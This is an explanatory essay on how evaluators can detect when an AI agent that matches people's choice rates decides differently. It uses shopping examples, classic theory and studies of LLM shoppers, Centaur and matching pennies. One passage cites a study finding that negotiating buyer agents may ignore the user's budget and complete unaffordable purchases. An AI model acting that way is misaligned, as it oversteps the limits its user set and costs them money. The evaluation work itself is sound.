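# Detecting when an agent that chooses like people decides in a different way

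## Same choices, different ways of deciding

An AI system can make the same choices as people, on average, but decide in a different way. In recent years, researchers have given AI systems the same gambles, games and shopping tasks as human volunteers, and the systems often choose each option about as often as people do. Whether their choices would still match if the task changed depends on how the systems decide. Psychologists and economists have spent decades developing methods to infer how people decide from what they choose, and these methods can now be used to study AI systems too.

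Most of the systems in these experiments are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to respond to, such as a description of two jars of jam and a request to pick one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which a developer might use to bring a model's answers closer to those of people in past experiments.

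### Two shoppers

In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Tom each complete 100 trials in an online store. On every trial, the store lists a standard and a premium version of a product, and the shopper buys one. Ruth weighs the difference in price against the difference in quality, and buys the premium version on 60 trials. Tom buys whichever version is listed first. The store happens to list the premium version first on 60 trials, so Tom also buys it 60 times.

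Ruth and Tom have the same *choice rate*, the share of trials on which an agent or group of agents picks a given option. Both choose the premium product 60% of the time. They differ in their *decision processes*, the steps by which an agent turns what it sees and remembers into a choice. Ruth's steps include reading two prices, while Tom picks the first product on the list. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation, whatever process produces it. Tom's policy gives the premium product a probability of 1 when it tops the list and 0 otherwise. Ruth's policy depends on price and quality and ignores the order.

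Now the store lists the premium product last every time. Ruth still buys it on about 60% of trials, but Tom's rate falls to 0%. If the store had instead doubled its price and left the order alone, Tom would have kept buying it on 60% of trials, while Ruth would have bought it less often.

Someone with the full records might have caught the difference earlier. If the store orders its list without regard to price or quality, Ruth and Tom buy the same thing on only about 52 trials in 100 (both premium on 0.6 × 0.6 of them, both standard on 0.4 × 0.4). If the store instead sorts by value for money, as Ruth judges it, the premium product comes first on exactly the trials on which she wants it, and the two shoppers agree on all 100. They now have *look-alike policies*, which produce nearly the same choices in the situations tested so far but different choices in others. Reshuffling the list will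 separate the two policies, but collecting more data from that store will not.

Researchers often score a forecast of choices by its *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL. The forecast gives each option a probability before the choice happens. The NLL is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the choice actually made, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the premium product 60% on every trial, and Tom buys it six times in ten. With natural logs, −ln 0.6 is 0.511 and −ln 0.4 is 0.916, so the score is

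(6 × 0.511 + 4 × 0.916) / 10 = 0.673

That is barely better than a coin flip, which scores 0.693. A forecaster who has noticed Tom's habit and gives 90% to whichever product comes first scores −ln 0.9, or 0.105. When the list order is random, the same forecast scores about 1.2 on Ruth, much worse than the coin flip, because she takes the top item only about half the time and each miss scores 2.3. In the store that sorts by value, though, the forecast scores 0.105 on Ruth too, and the forecaster could easily conclude that she shops by position.

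The same problem arises in real systems. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) tested shoppers built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. When such a model picks the top-left product on a shelf, and that product is labeled A, it may be responding to the product, its position at the top of the image or the letter. The researchers varied products, labels and positions independently to separate these effects. In shelf photos with the labeled products painted gray, which removed any reason to prefer one product over another, the model Qwen3.8-Flash still answered A 45.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% if its answers had been spread evenly.

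Yet the synthetic shoppers matched real purchase records well. The categories in their baskets appeared in a household's later trips about as often as the categories from one of its own past trips (29.1% against 28.8%). Kim and colleagues conclude that these models make good synthetic shoppers once someone measures and subtracts the label and position effects. Their correction reduced the share of A answers to 13.9%. A retailer forecasting baskets in an unchanged store could reasonably rely on the match with purchase records alone. A manufacturer testing a new pack also needs the correction, to avoid attributing the effect of shelf position to the pack.

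### Marr's three levels

"Deciding in the same way" can mean several things. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, described information-processing systems at three levels that help to sort these meanings. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Marr used the example of a cash register, which solves the problem of addition, so the total does not depend on the order of the groceries. The procedure might be to add the rightmost digits and carry, and the machinery might be metal wheels or electrical circuits. Two registers can give identical totals while one works in decimal and the other in binary.

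Ruth and Tom differ at the computational level because she is trying to get good value, while he is trying to get the shopping over with. Suppose Ruth has a sister who cares about price and quality exactly as much as she does. Ruth compares the two prices, then the two qualities, and decides which difference matters more. Her sister gives each product an overall score and buys the one with the higher score. If both simply add up the same weights, they will buy the same product in every possible store, so they share a policy and a problem and differ only in procedure. Their choices alone can never reveal this difference, but it may show in how long they take or what they look at first.

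People and language models have different machinery, so the claim that a model decides as people do has to be about the problem it solves or the procedure it uses. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) report that context shifted models' product choices as it shifts people's, but mostly did not change the models' sensitivity to price and quality as it does in people.

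Language models are unusual at the computational level because their developers set the training problem, and so know that it is to predict the next piece of text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make use of this in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Traces of the training problem can surface in unrelated tasks. In one test they describe, GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. A person counting letters one by one has no special trouble with 29. An evaluator who tried only lists of 30 would have concluded that GPT-4 counts very well.

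### Who depends on the match

Social scientists have reason to check whether language models decide the way people do, because some now use models in place of human participants. Models are cheap and fast, and they don't get tired. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually justify the substitution. They compare the model with people on some tasks, then run it alone on related tasks for which nobody has human data. If the match doesn't carry over to the new tasks, the researcher reports a finding about people that holds only for the model.

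Models' mixed record of reproducing human results makes this a real concern. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss, of 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but not reliably their size.

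Small prediction errors bias a study's results when they correlate with the variable being studied. Hullman and colleagues give the example of regressing charitable donations on political affiliation. In an illustration with invented numbers, supporters of both parties give $10 on average, but the model predicts $10.50 for one party and $9.50 for the other. The average error is zero and each group's prediction is off by only 5%, but the study finds a $1 partisan gap that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. Using those labels in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

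A match can also come from memory. Training text includes famous experiments, so a model may be repeating a published result. A new scenario has no published result to repeat. The model may also be responding to wording. In the realization effect, people's appetite for risk after a loss depends on whether the loss is settled or still on paper. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that the experimenter conveys that status entirely through phrasing, so a model sensitive to phrasing could show the effect without keeping any mental account of settled and unsettled losses.

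Hullman and colleagues still see many uses for models in exploratory work, such as spotting a confusing question or choosing which of several designs to run with people. For firmer conclusions, they favor collecting a smaller human sample alongside the model's answers and using it to correct the model's errors statistically. Under stated assumptions, that correction works whatever process produced the answers. This is a fair argument that many studies don't need to know the process.

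A firm that lets an AI agent buy or negotiate for it has little reason to care whether the agent thinks like its purchasing staff, so long as the agent responds to prices, quality and limits as the staff would when the offers change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents respond to in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and tags at random. The agents responded to price and ratings in the expected direction, but they also responded to the layout. By the study's estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to buy a product from the top row as an otherwise identical one directly below it; for Gemini 2.5 Flash the ratio was about 1.4. GPT-4.1 favored the leftmost column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right.

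Newer models have since replaced all three, and replacing a model can itself change what an agent buys. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from a preview version, it switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. So a firm might check an agent's purchases against its own buyers' choices and find them sensible, then get different purchases after a store redesign or a model update, even with the same instructions. Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agent to ignore position did little to help. Agents that negotiate can cost users money more directly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that bargain with one another for consumers and merchants, identifies a risk that buyer agents ignore the user's budget and complete purchases the user cannot afford.

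The problem is hardest for evaluators who want to know what a model values. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that much of the testing of moral competence in language models checks whether their judgments match people's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that the test scenarios tend to highlight the morally relevant features already, and that the tests focus on predicting the verdict and neglect the reasoning. An evaluator who assumes that matching verdicts mean shared values may approve a model for work in which the right verdict depends on something the test cases never varied.

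In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. They first trained each copy on documents that explained the preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing the preferences. Afterward, the affordability copy favored cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. A questionnaire about cheese would probably not have distinguished the two copies. Li and colleagues created this difference deliberately, so how often ordinary training produces one by accident is still an open question.

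People are an imperfect standard here too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 55 people and ten language models reported on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was weak for both, at 0.4 for the people and 0.3 for the models. Some researchers think the doubts about models have gone too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when leading models wrote scoring guides for analyses of moral cases, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in guides written by humans. This is better evidence that models decide as people do than matching verdicts would be, because it concerns the reasons. But a model that can list the right considerations may still choose on other grounds, as people do. To find out, an evaluator would have to change those considerations one at a time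 and see whether the choice changes.

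## State the claim, and know what choices alone can show

The statement that an agent chooses like people can mean several things, and evidence for a weak version may not support a strong one. An evaluator should therefore write the claim down before testing it, specifying the agent and its version, the people, the situations, and how close the choices must be to count as a match. "The model shops like our customers" is too vague to be proved false. A testable version would be "With this prompt, the model's share of premium purchases stays within five percentage points of our customers' when prices rise by up to 20%."

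### Five claims, from weak to strong

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice rates | Totals from enough trials | Forecasting total sales in an unchanged store |
| Same policy in the tested situations | Choice probabilities compared situation by situation | Recommending products from the current range |
| Same response to specified changes | Experiments that make each change for both the agent and people | Trying out a new price, or letting an agent buy for a firm |
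| Same procedure | Process data, and tests on which rival procedures disagree | Treating the agent as a theory of how people decide |
| Same internal machinery | Measurements inside both, and interventions on both | Predicting the effects of a brain injury or a drug |

Process data are records of how an agent reached a choice, such as what it looked up, how long it took, what reasoning it wrote down and what happened inside it.

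The first three claims are about behavior. Each includes the ones above it, because matching people's response to a change means matching their choices before and after it. The last two claims are about what produces the behavior, and they can be true even when the agent's behavior differs from people's.

Ruth and Tom, who both buy the premium product on 60 trials in 100, satisfy only the weakest claim. Even that claim is hard to establish with 100 trials each, because the 95% margin on the difference between their rates is about 14 percentage points. An agent whose true rate is 50% could easily be indistinguishable from Ruth. With 1,000 trials each, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

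In the store that sorts by value for money, Ruth and Tom also have the same policy in every tested situation, but they choose differently as soon as the list order changes. Ruth and her sister, who scores each product separately, respond identically to every change and differ only in how they decide. Researchers who claim that a language model's internal workings match a person's usually mean the looser claim that patterns of activity inside the model correspond to patterns in the brain.

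An agent could also follow Ruth's procedure exactly but give price half as much weight. It would fail the weakest claim, yet a psychologist might learn more from it than from Tom. A mismatch in choice rates therefore doesn't prove that the procedures differ.

Real systems can produce closely matching outputs while computing them differently. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small language models with people who had guessed the last word of about 3,000 sentences. The output word probabilities of two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92. The researchers then read off the provisional prediction at each layer. The probabilities changed sharply at the very end of GPT-2 but built up gradually in Pythia, a difference that nobody could have found from the output probabilities alone. Part of that difference probably comes from the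 way Pythia encodes words, which affects how well the method can read its middle layers.

### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* considers machines with a finite number of states. The experimenter feeds in one input at a time and sees an output that depends only on the current state. The current state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter may even have the full wiring diagram and lack only the starting state.

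Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. Moore proved that there is a machine in which every pair of states is distinguishable, yet no experiment on a single copy can reveal which state it started in. A box with a lamp and two buttons shows why. The lamp is on in state D and off in states A, B and C.

| Current state | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
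|---|---|---|
| A | D | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | D | D |
| D | B | B |

Suppose the lamp starts off. Button 0 would distinguish A from B, because it turns the lamp on from A but not from B. Button 1 would distinguish A from C, because it turns the lamp on from C but not from A. But button 0 sends both A and C to D, after which nothing can distinguish them, and button 1 likewise sends both A and B to C. Whichever button the experimenter presses first, they can no longer learn what the other would have revealed. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the velocity of an electron.

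A person who has seen a gamble described as a loss can't go back and see it for the first time as a gain. But an evaluator can restart a language model with fixed weights from the same prompt as often as they like, so they can test its response to each description without it having seen the other.

Moore's second limit applies to models as much as to people. For any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later. For example, a shopper with a built-in counter could weigh price against quality for its first 1,000 purchases and then buy by list position. It would match Ruth in any test of those 1,000 purchases.

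An experimenter can rule out such machines only by making assumptions. If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, then some finite experiment will identify the machine, apart from differences that never affect its output. That experiment may be far too long to run. Until someone tries the right one of 10,000 codes, a safe with a four-digit code behaves like a safe that never opens. If a language model changes its behavior after one particular sentence, there are vastly more possible sentences to try.

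No experiment, however long, can distinguish two machines that give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Therefore, even in principle, choices can establish at most an agent's policy.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson took up the question of procedure during a dispute over mental imagery. One camp held that people think partly in pictures, and the other that they think in sentence-like descriptions. Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behavior could not settle the dispute.

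A theory of thinking has two parts, a representation and the processes that act on it, and an experiment only ever tests them together. Suppose two representations draw the same distinctions. Then some function f turns each state of the first into exactly one state of the second, and its inverse f⁻¹ turns it back. If the first theory has a process T that changes its states, give the second theory the process

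T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

which means translate back, apply T, and translate forward again. Add the same translations where information comes in and where responses go out. The second theory now predicts the same response to every stimulus, however different its representation is.

Marr's two cash registers, one decimal and one binary, are related in this way. Their totals always agree, but their timing might differ. Suppose each carry takes a moment. Adding 1 to 199 takes two carries in decimal and three in binary, while adding 1 to 127 takes none in decimal and seven in binary. The decimal register would take longer on the first sum than on the second, and the binary register would take longer on the second, so timing both sums would tell the registers apart. But a theorist determined to defend the wrong register could add delays in the right places until the times matched too.

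In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson had proved a theorem but that it did not support his conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. If a picture keeps details that a description drops, no such function exists, and the two theories can predict different behavior. Another fallacy was giving a model equal credit for accommodating data that supported its rival.

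Hayes-Roth's reply matters a lot in practice because an evaluator usually compares a few definite procedures with definite limits on memory and time, and these can produce different behavior. Anderson's argument is strongest when a theorist may adjust the processes after seeing the results, which is a good reason to fix them beforehand. Anderson allowed that physiological data might settle the question, and researchers can get far more data of that kind from a language model than from a brain, because they can record every activation in the model.

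### Preferences and mistakes

An evaluator who wants to know what an agent values faces a further obstacle. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generously assume that an observer already knows a person's entire policy, π, and can predict every choice. The observer then tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives the value to the person of each action in each state. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π.

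Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the policy π, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. Tom, for example, always buys the first product on the list. He may value buying first-listed products and be perfectly rational, value nothing and act from habit, or hate buying first-listed products and reliably do the opposite of what would please him. Watching Tom in more stores will not show which is true, because each account reproduces his whole policy, including what he would do in stores he has never visited. If an assistant picks the wrong reward function and maximizes it on Tom's behalf, the loss could be at least half of the worst possible loss.

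We can't tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite by choosing the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the program for π alone. The three odd accounts of Tom need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest available. And if a sensible pair fits, so does the pair with both parts reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and plans backward. Reversing them adds almost nothing to the program's length.

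A realistic account probably needs a longer program because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, but this part of the argument is only a conjecture. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs depend on writing the programs in a "reasonable" language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account the shortest.

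People constantly attribute preferences to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An evaluator can use them too, as long as they are explicit. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 bought more often from the top row of a mock store, almost anyone would say it was trying to get good value and made an error, not that it liked top rows. That is surely the right reading, but the purchases alone don't establish it. An evaluator who only wants to forecast what the model will buy doesn't need to settle this, because knowing the model's policy is enough.

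### When the rules change

An agent's decision rule that an evaluator has measured in one setting may fail in another because people change their own rules. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. At the time, governments used statistical relations from past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that those relations depend on people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes those expectations.

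One of Lucas's examples concerned inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, suppose unemployment follows

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where π now stands for inflation and πᵉ for the inflation people expect, all in percent. For years inflation moves around an average of 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who plots the data finds that u = 6 − 0.5π, with an excellent fit. It seems to follow that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. The government tries it. At first unemployment falls, but once people expect 6% the bracket is zero, and unemployment is back at 5%.

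The same thing can happen to an AI agent that learns from people's choices. Suppose a store sometimes cuts the price of a bag of coffee from $10 to $8 for a week, and Ruth then buys two bags instead of one because she expects the price to go back up. An agent trained on her purchases learns to buy two bags at $8. Then the store makes $8 the permanent price. Ruth no longer has a reason to stock up, so she goes back to about one bag a week, while the agent keeps buying two. The agent had matched her perfectly while the discounts were temporary, and more data from that period would not have revealed the problem.

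Lucas proposed modeling what stays fixed when the regime changes, such as people's preferences, and working out their new decision rule from that. But this requires inferring preferences from behavior, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Economists usually avoid it by assuming that people make the best use of the information they have.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which does well under a large enough set of changes in conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model records what affects what, so it can predict the result of changing something as well as the usual pattern of events.

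The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a café will be full, and wins a dollar if it is right. The experimenter announces that a coach party will fill the café on a random share q of days, and raises q gradually. The agent switches from betting "not full" to betting "full" at q = 0.375. If it bets optimally, the chance of a full café must be exactly one half at that point:

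0.375 + 0.625 × P = 0.5

This gives P = 0.2, the agent's probability of a full café without the coach party. Richens and Everitt combine many such changes to recover the rest of the causal model, including links between variables that the agent never observes directly.

The theorem holds under demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable that affects its payoff, and with random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not alter that environment, which covers prediction but excludes most bargaining. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do alter the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, but this is no real restriction, since an agent that copes without being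 told would also cope if told. The theorem still applies if the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, but the recovered model is then slightly wrong, by an amount that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and may omit weak causal links.

Predicting human choices can meet these conditions. An agent that predicted people nearly as well as possible under every such change would have to contain a causal model of what drives their choices, which in the coffee example includes Ruth's expectation about next week's price. It could still reach its predictions by a procedure quite unlike hers. Richens and Everitt show that the information is present in the agent's policy, but they do not show how the agent stores or uses it. Testing a few changes falls far short of their conditions, but each test the agent passes narrows down what it could have missed.

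### Is prediction enough?

A good predictor can be useful for some purposes even if nobody understands it. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Richens and Everitt mention a finding that it did not improve understanding of how proteins fold, but biologists use its predictions anyway. A retailer or a hospital might reasonably want such a predictor for human behavior.

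The comparison between predicting behavior and predicting protein structure has a weakness, which the Lucas critique helps to show. People respond to new rules, while a protein folds the same way whether or not someone has forecast its shape. A predictor of behavior therefore needs more frequent checking than a predictor of proteins.

Much of the recent argument concerns Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments and presented in *Nature* in 2025. They proposed it as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur predicted human players of a game better than artificial ones, as people do, and took this as a sign that it had picked up something important about cognition. He agreed that it did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but hoped it could serve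 as a benchmark for such theories. That is a modest and sensible use, because if Centaur predicts choices much better than a theory does, the choices contain some regularity that the theory has missed.

Other researchers think prediction is the wrong goal. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, told the newspaper that it was "a red herring" here because no theory of cognition had gone into building the model. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur's makers did not test it severely. They also say it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes or give it absurd instructions. They add that even if Centaur passed such tests, it would leave the behavior unexplained.

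Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) go further in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule things out. No serious theory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if its training data contained it. If its predictions failed, nobody would know whether this refuted the data, the training method, the architecture or one of its 70 billion parameters. The paper takes its title from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too loose to be false.

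This argument is convincing against treating the training method as a theory, but less so against the finished model, which makes definite predictions that experiments can contradict. Orr and colleagues also raise a simpler problem with the comparison. In one experiment, people saw colors on a screen and pressed a key as fast as they could, while Centaur received a written account of the trials, with response times printed as text. At the time of their comment, nobody had given people the written version. Even if Centaur's responses matched people's perfectly, we wouldn't know whether people would do the written task in the same way.

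Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to measure the gap between behavior and mechanism. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a model is humanlike. They warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is explaining a system's performance with the theory that explains human performance because the system performs like people. Their main test uses a game in which the player first picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other. The player then picks an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure.

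The framework includes a scoring grid, on which Centaur scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance on this game and 0.17 for structure. It met only one of four structural requirements, keeping information available between the first choice and the outcome. It failed the other three, which were having a limited memory, updating stored values after each outcome, and planning with the odds of reaching each planet. Its overall score was 0.42, with structure counting for half the total and breadth of abilities for a quarter. Changing the weights by up to 30% gave overall scores from 0.32 to 0.51.

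The low structure score is weaker evidence than it looks. Da Pelo and colleagues marked planning as absent because Centaur's architecture has no explicit component for it, but they did not look for planning in the network's activations, where training might have produced it. Their case is stronger for memory, since Centaur can consult the whole written history of the game, while people can hold only three or four items in mind.

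Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other systems could match Centaur's fit without its training on human choices. They gave five general language models a file describing the rewards in the game, and scored their predictions of human choices by NLL, where lower is better. The five scored between 0.54 and 0.58, against 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a standard cognitive model. But the file listed which aliens would pay out on the current trial, which no human player knew. When the researchers removed that information and retested two of the models, their scores rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from a coin flip.

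That control weakens the suggestion that ordinary language models predict people about as well as Centaur does, but it supports the broader warning about scores. A system that had seen the answers scored better than a cognitive model built to describe how people learn them, because people tend to choose the aliens that give rewards.

Centaur's makers have since accepted several of these concerns. In *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, who include Binz and Schulz, acknowledge that models trained on human behavior may rely on shortcuts, drift toward an average person and fail when conditions really change. They recommend using such models to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses in experiments with people. Orr and colleagues would keep Centaur as a predictor where errors do little harm or conditions are stable. The two groups therefore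 agree more about how to use these models than their titles suggest, and their remaining dispute is mostly about whether the models bring anyone closer to a theory.

Jagadish and colleagues also accept that different mechanisms can produce indistinguishable behavior, and they propose that candidate models should have to predict brain recordings as well as choices. That requirement would need a demanding measure. Da Pelo and colleagues gave language models an example of average activity across 14 brain regions, then asked them to generate activity for each decision in the rocket game. The best model's output correlated with the human recordings at 0.93, although its absolute values were far from the recorded ones. Much of that correlation may come from copying the example, since some regions are more active than others throughout the game. A better test would measure how well a model predicts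 changes in activity from one decision to the next.

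## Compare individuals, trials and conditions as well as averages

A choice rate is an average that usually pools several people, many trials and more than one version of the task. An agent can match the average without deciding like any of the people in it. An evaluator can often discover this from existing data.

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose ten people are learning which of two keys goes with a symbol. Each person guesses at first and is right half the time, then suddenly works out the answer and makes no more mistakes. The first person works it out after trial 1, the second after trial 2, and so on. On trial 1 everyone is guessing, so the group's expected accuracy is 50%. On trial 2 one person knows the answer and nine are guessing, so it is 55%. It rises by 5 points on each trial until it reaches 100% on trial 11.

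The group curve rises smoothly even though no individual improves gradually. On trial 6 it is at 75% because five people are certain to be right and the other five have an even chance. An agent trained to reproduce the curve might improve by 5 points per trial, which would match the group average on every trial but not the way any of the ten people learn. It would also predict individuals poorly. A forecaster who gives everyone a 75% chance on trial 6 has an expected NLL of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for one who knows which people have worked it out.

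Individual records would show whether people learned suddenly or gradually. Among the answers before their last mistake, a sudden learner would be right about half the time from start to finish, while a gradual learner would be right more often in the later answers.

The psychologist William Estes warned in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that the shape of a group curve doesn't reveal the shape of the individual curves behind it. He still wanted psychologists to use group curves. A researcher with a definite theory of how individuals learn can work out what the group curve should look like, and drop the theory if the data disagree. In some cases, averaging doesn't distort the shape. If everyone improves along a straight line, the group does too, and its slope is the average of the individual slopes.

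Averaging can mislead even within one person. In the 1970s and 1980s, many psychologists believed that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, so that a child given 3 + 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9." If so, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and in many studies they did. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes Siegler's 1987 experiment, in which he timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. The averaged times again fitted the theory. But the children reported five strategies, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

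Children's accounts of their own thinking aren't always right. In a later study by Siegler and a student, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. In the 1987 experiment, however, the solution times supported the children's accounts. On trials where they reported counting up from the larger number, the theory explained 86% of the variation in those times. On the other trials, it always explained less than 40%.

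The mix of strategies also depended on the problems. Children counted up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1, where it saves a lot of counting, than on 5 + 5. When the later study introduced problems such as 2 + 23, counting up from the larger number rose from 15% to 65% of all trials with counting within two sessions. An agent that matched the children's average times on one set of problems could therefore fail to match them on another, even if no child had learned anything new. Researchers can estimate such a mixture from the choices, without asking people which strategy they used.

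### Matching pennies

With language models, an average often pools several versions of the prompt as well. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) shows how much this can hide. The experiment uses a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices are predictable will lose to an opponent who notices, so it helps to choose at random.

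In Foster's version, which comes from the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, a player called Row chooses Top or Bottom while a player called Column chooses Left or Right. Row has one special prize, for Top and Left. With a base prize of $10 and the special prize set at eight times that, the payoffs are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
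| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects 10p + 20(1 − p) dollars from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p = 1/2. At any other value, Column would always pick the better side, and Row could then gain by changing strategy. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 80q + 10(1 − q) dollars from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/8.

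If the special prize is only $20, the same calculation gives p = 1/2 and q = 1/2. Raising Row's prize therefore changes Column's best strategy but not Row's. People don't play this way. With the large prize, 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose Top.

Foster had six models play the game. Three have downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The special prize was two, four or eight times a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, though no money changed hands. Foster labelled the two options with neutral letters, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning each pair to the options, and both orders of listing the options, which makes 12 versions of every prompt. Each model played both roles and made every decision in a fresh conversation. The downloadable models answered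 each version 40 times and the commercial ones 10 times.

These are the choices, in percent, that the models made when they reasoned before answering. The randomizer is a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Top, prize doubled | Top, prize × 8 | Top, prize × 8, with randomizer | Left, prize × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 50.3 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
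| Nemotron 3.5 | 50.1 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7 | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |

With the prize multiplied by eight, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the human 96%. With the prize only doubled, they almost always took whichever option the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. Half the prompts listed Top first, so the models chose Top about half the time overall and appeared to randomize perfectly.

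The design guaranteed that any agent, however biased, would end up near 50%. When the prize is only doubled, swapping Top with Bottom and Left with Right gives the same game. Every prompt therefore appears twice among the 12 versions, once with a given letter standing for Top and once with it standing for Bottom.

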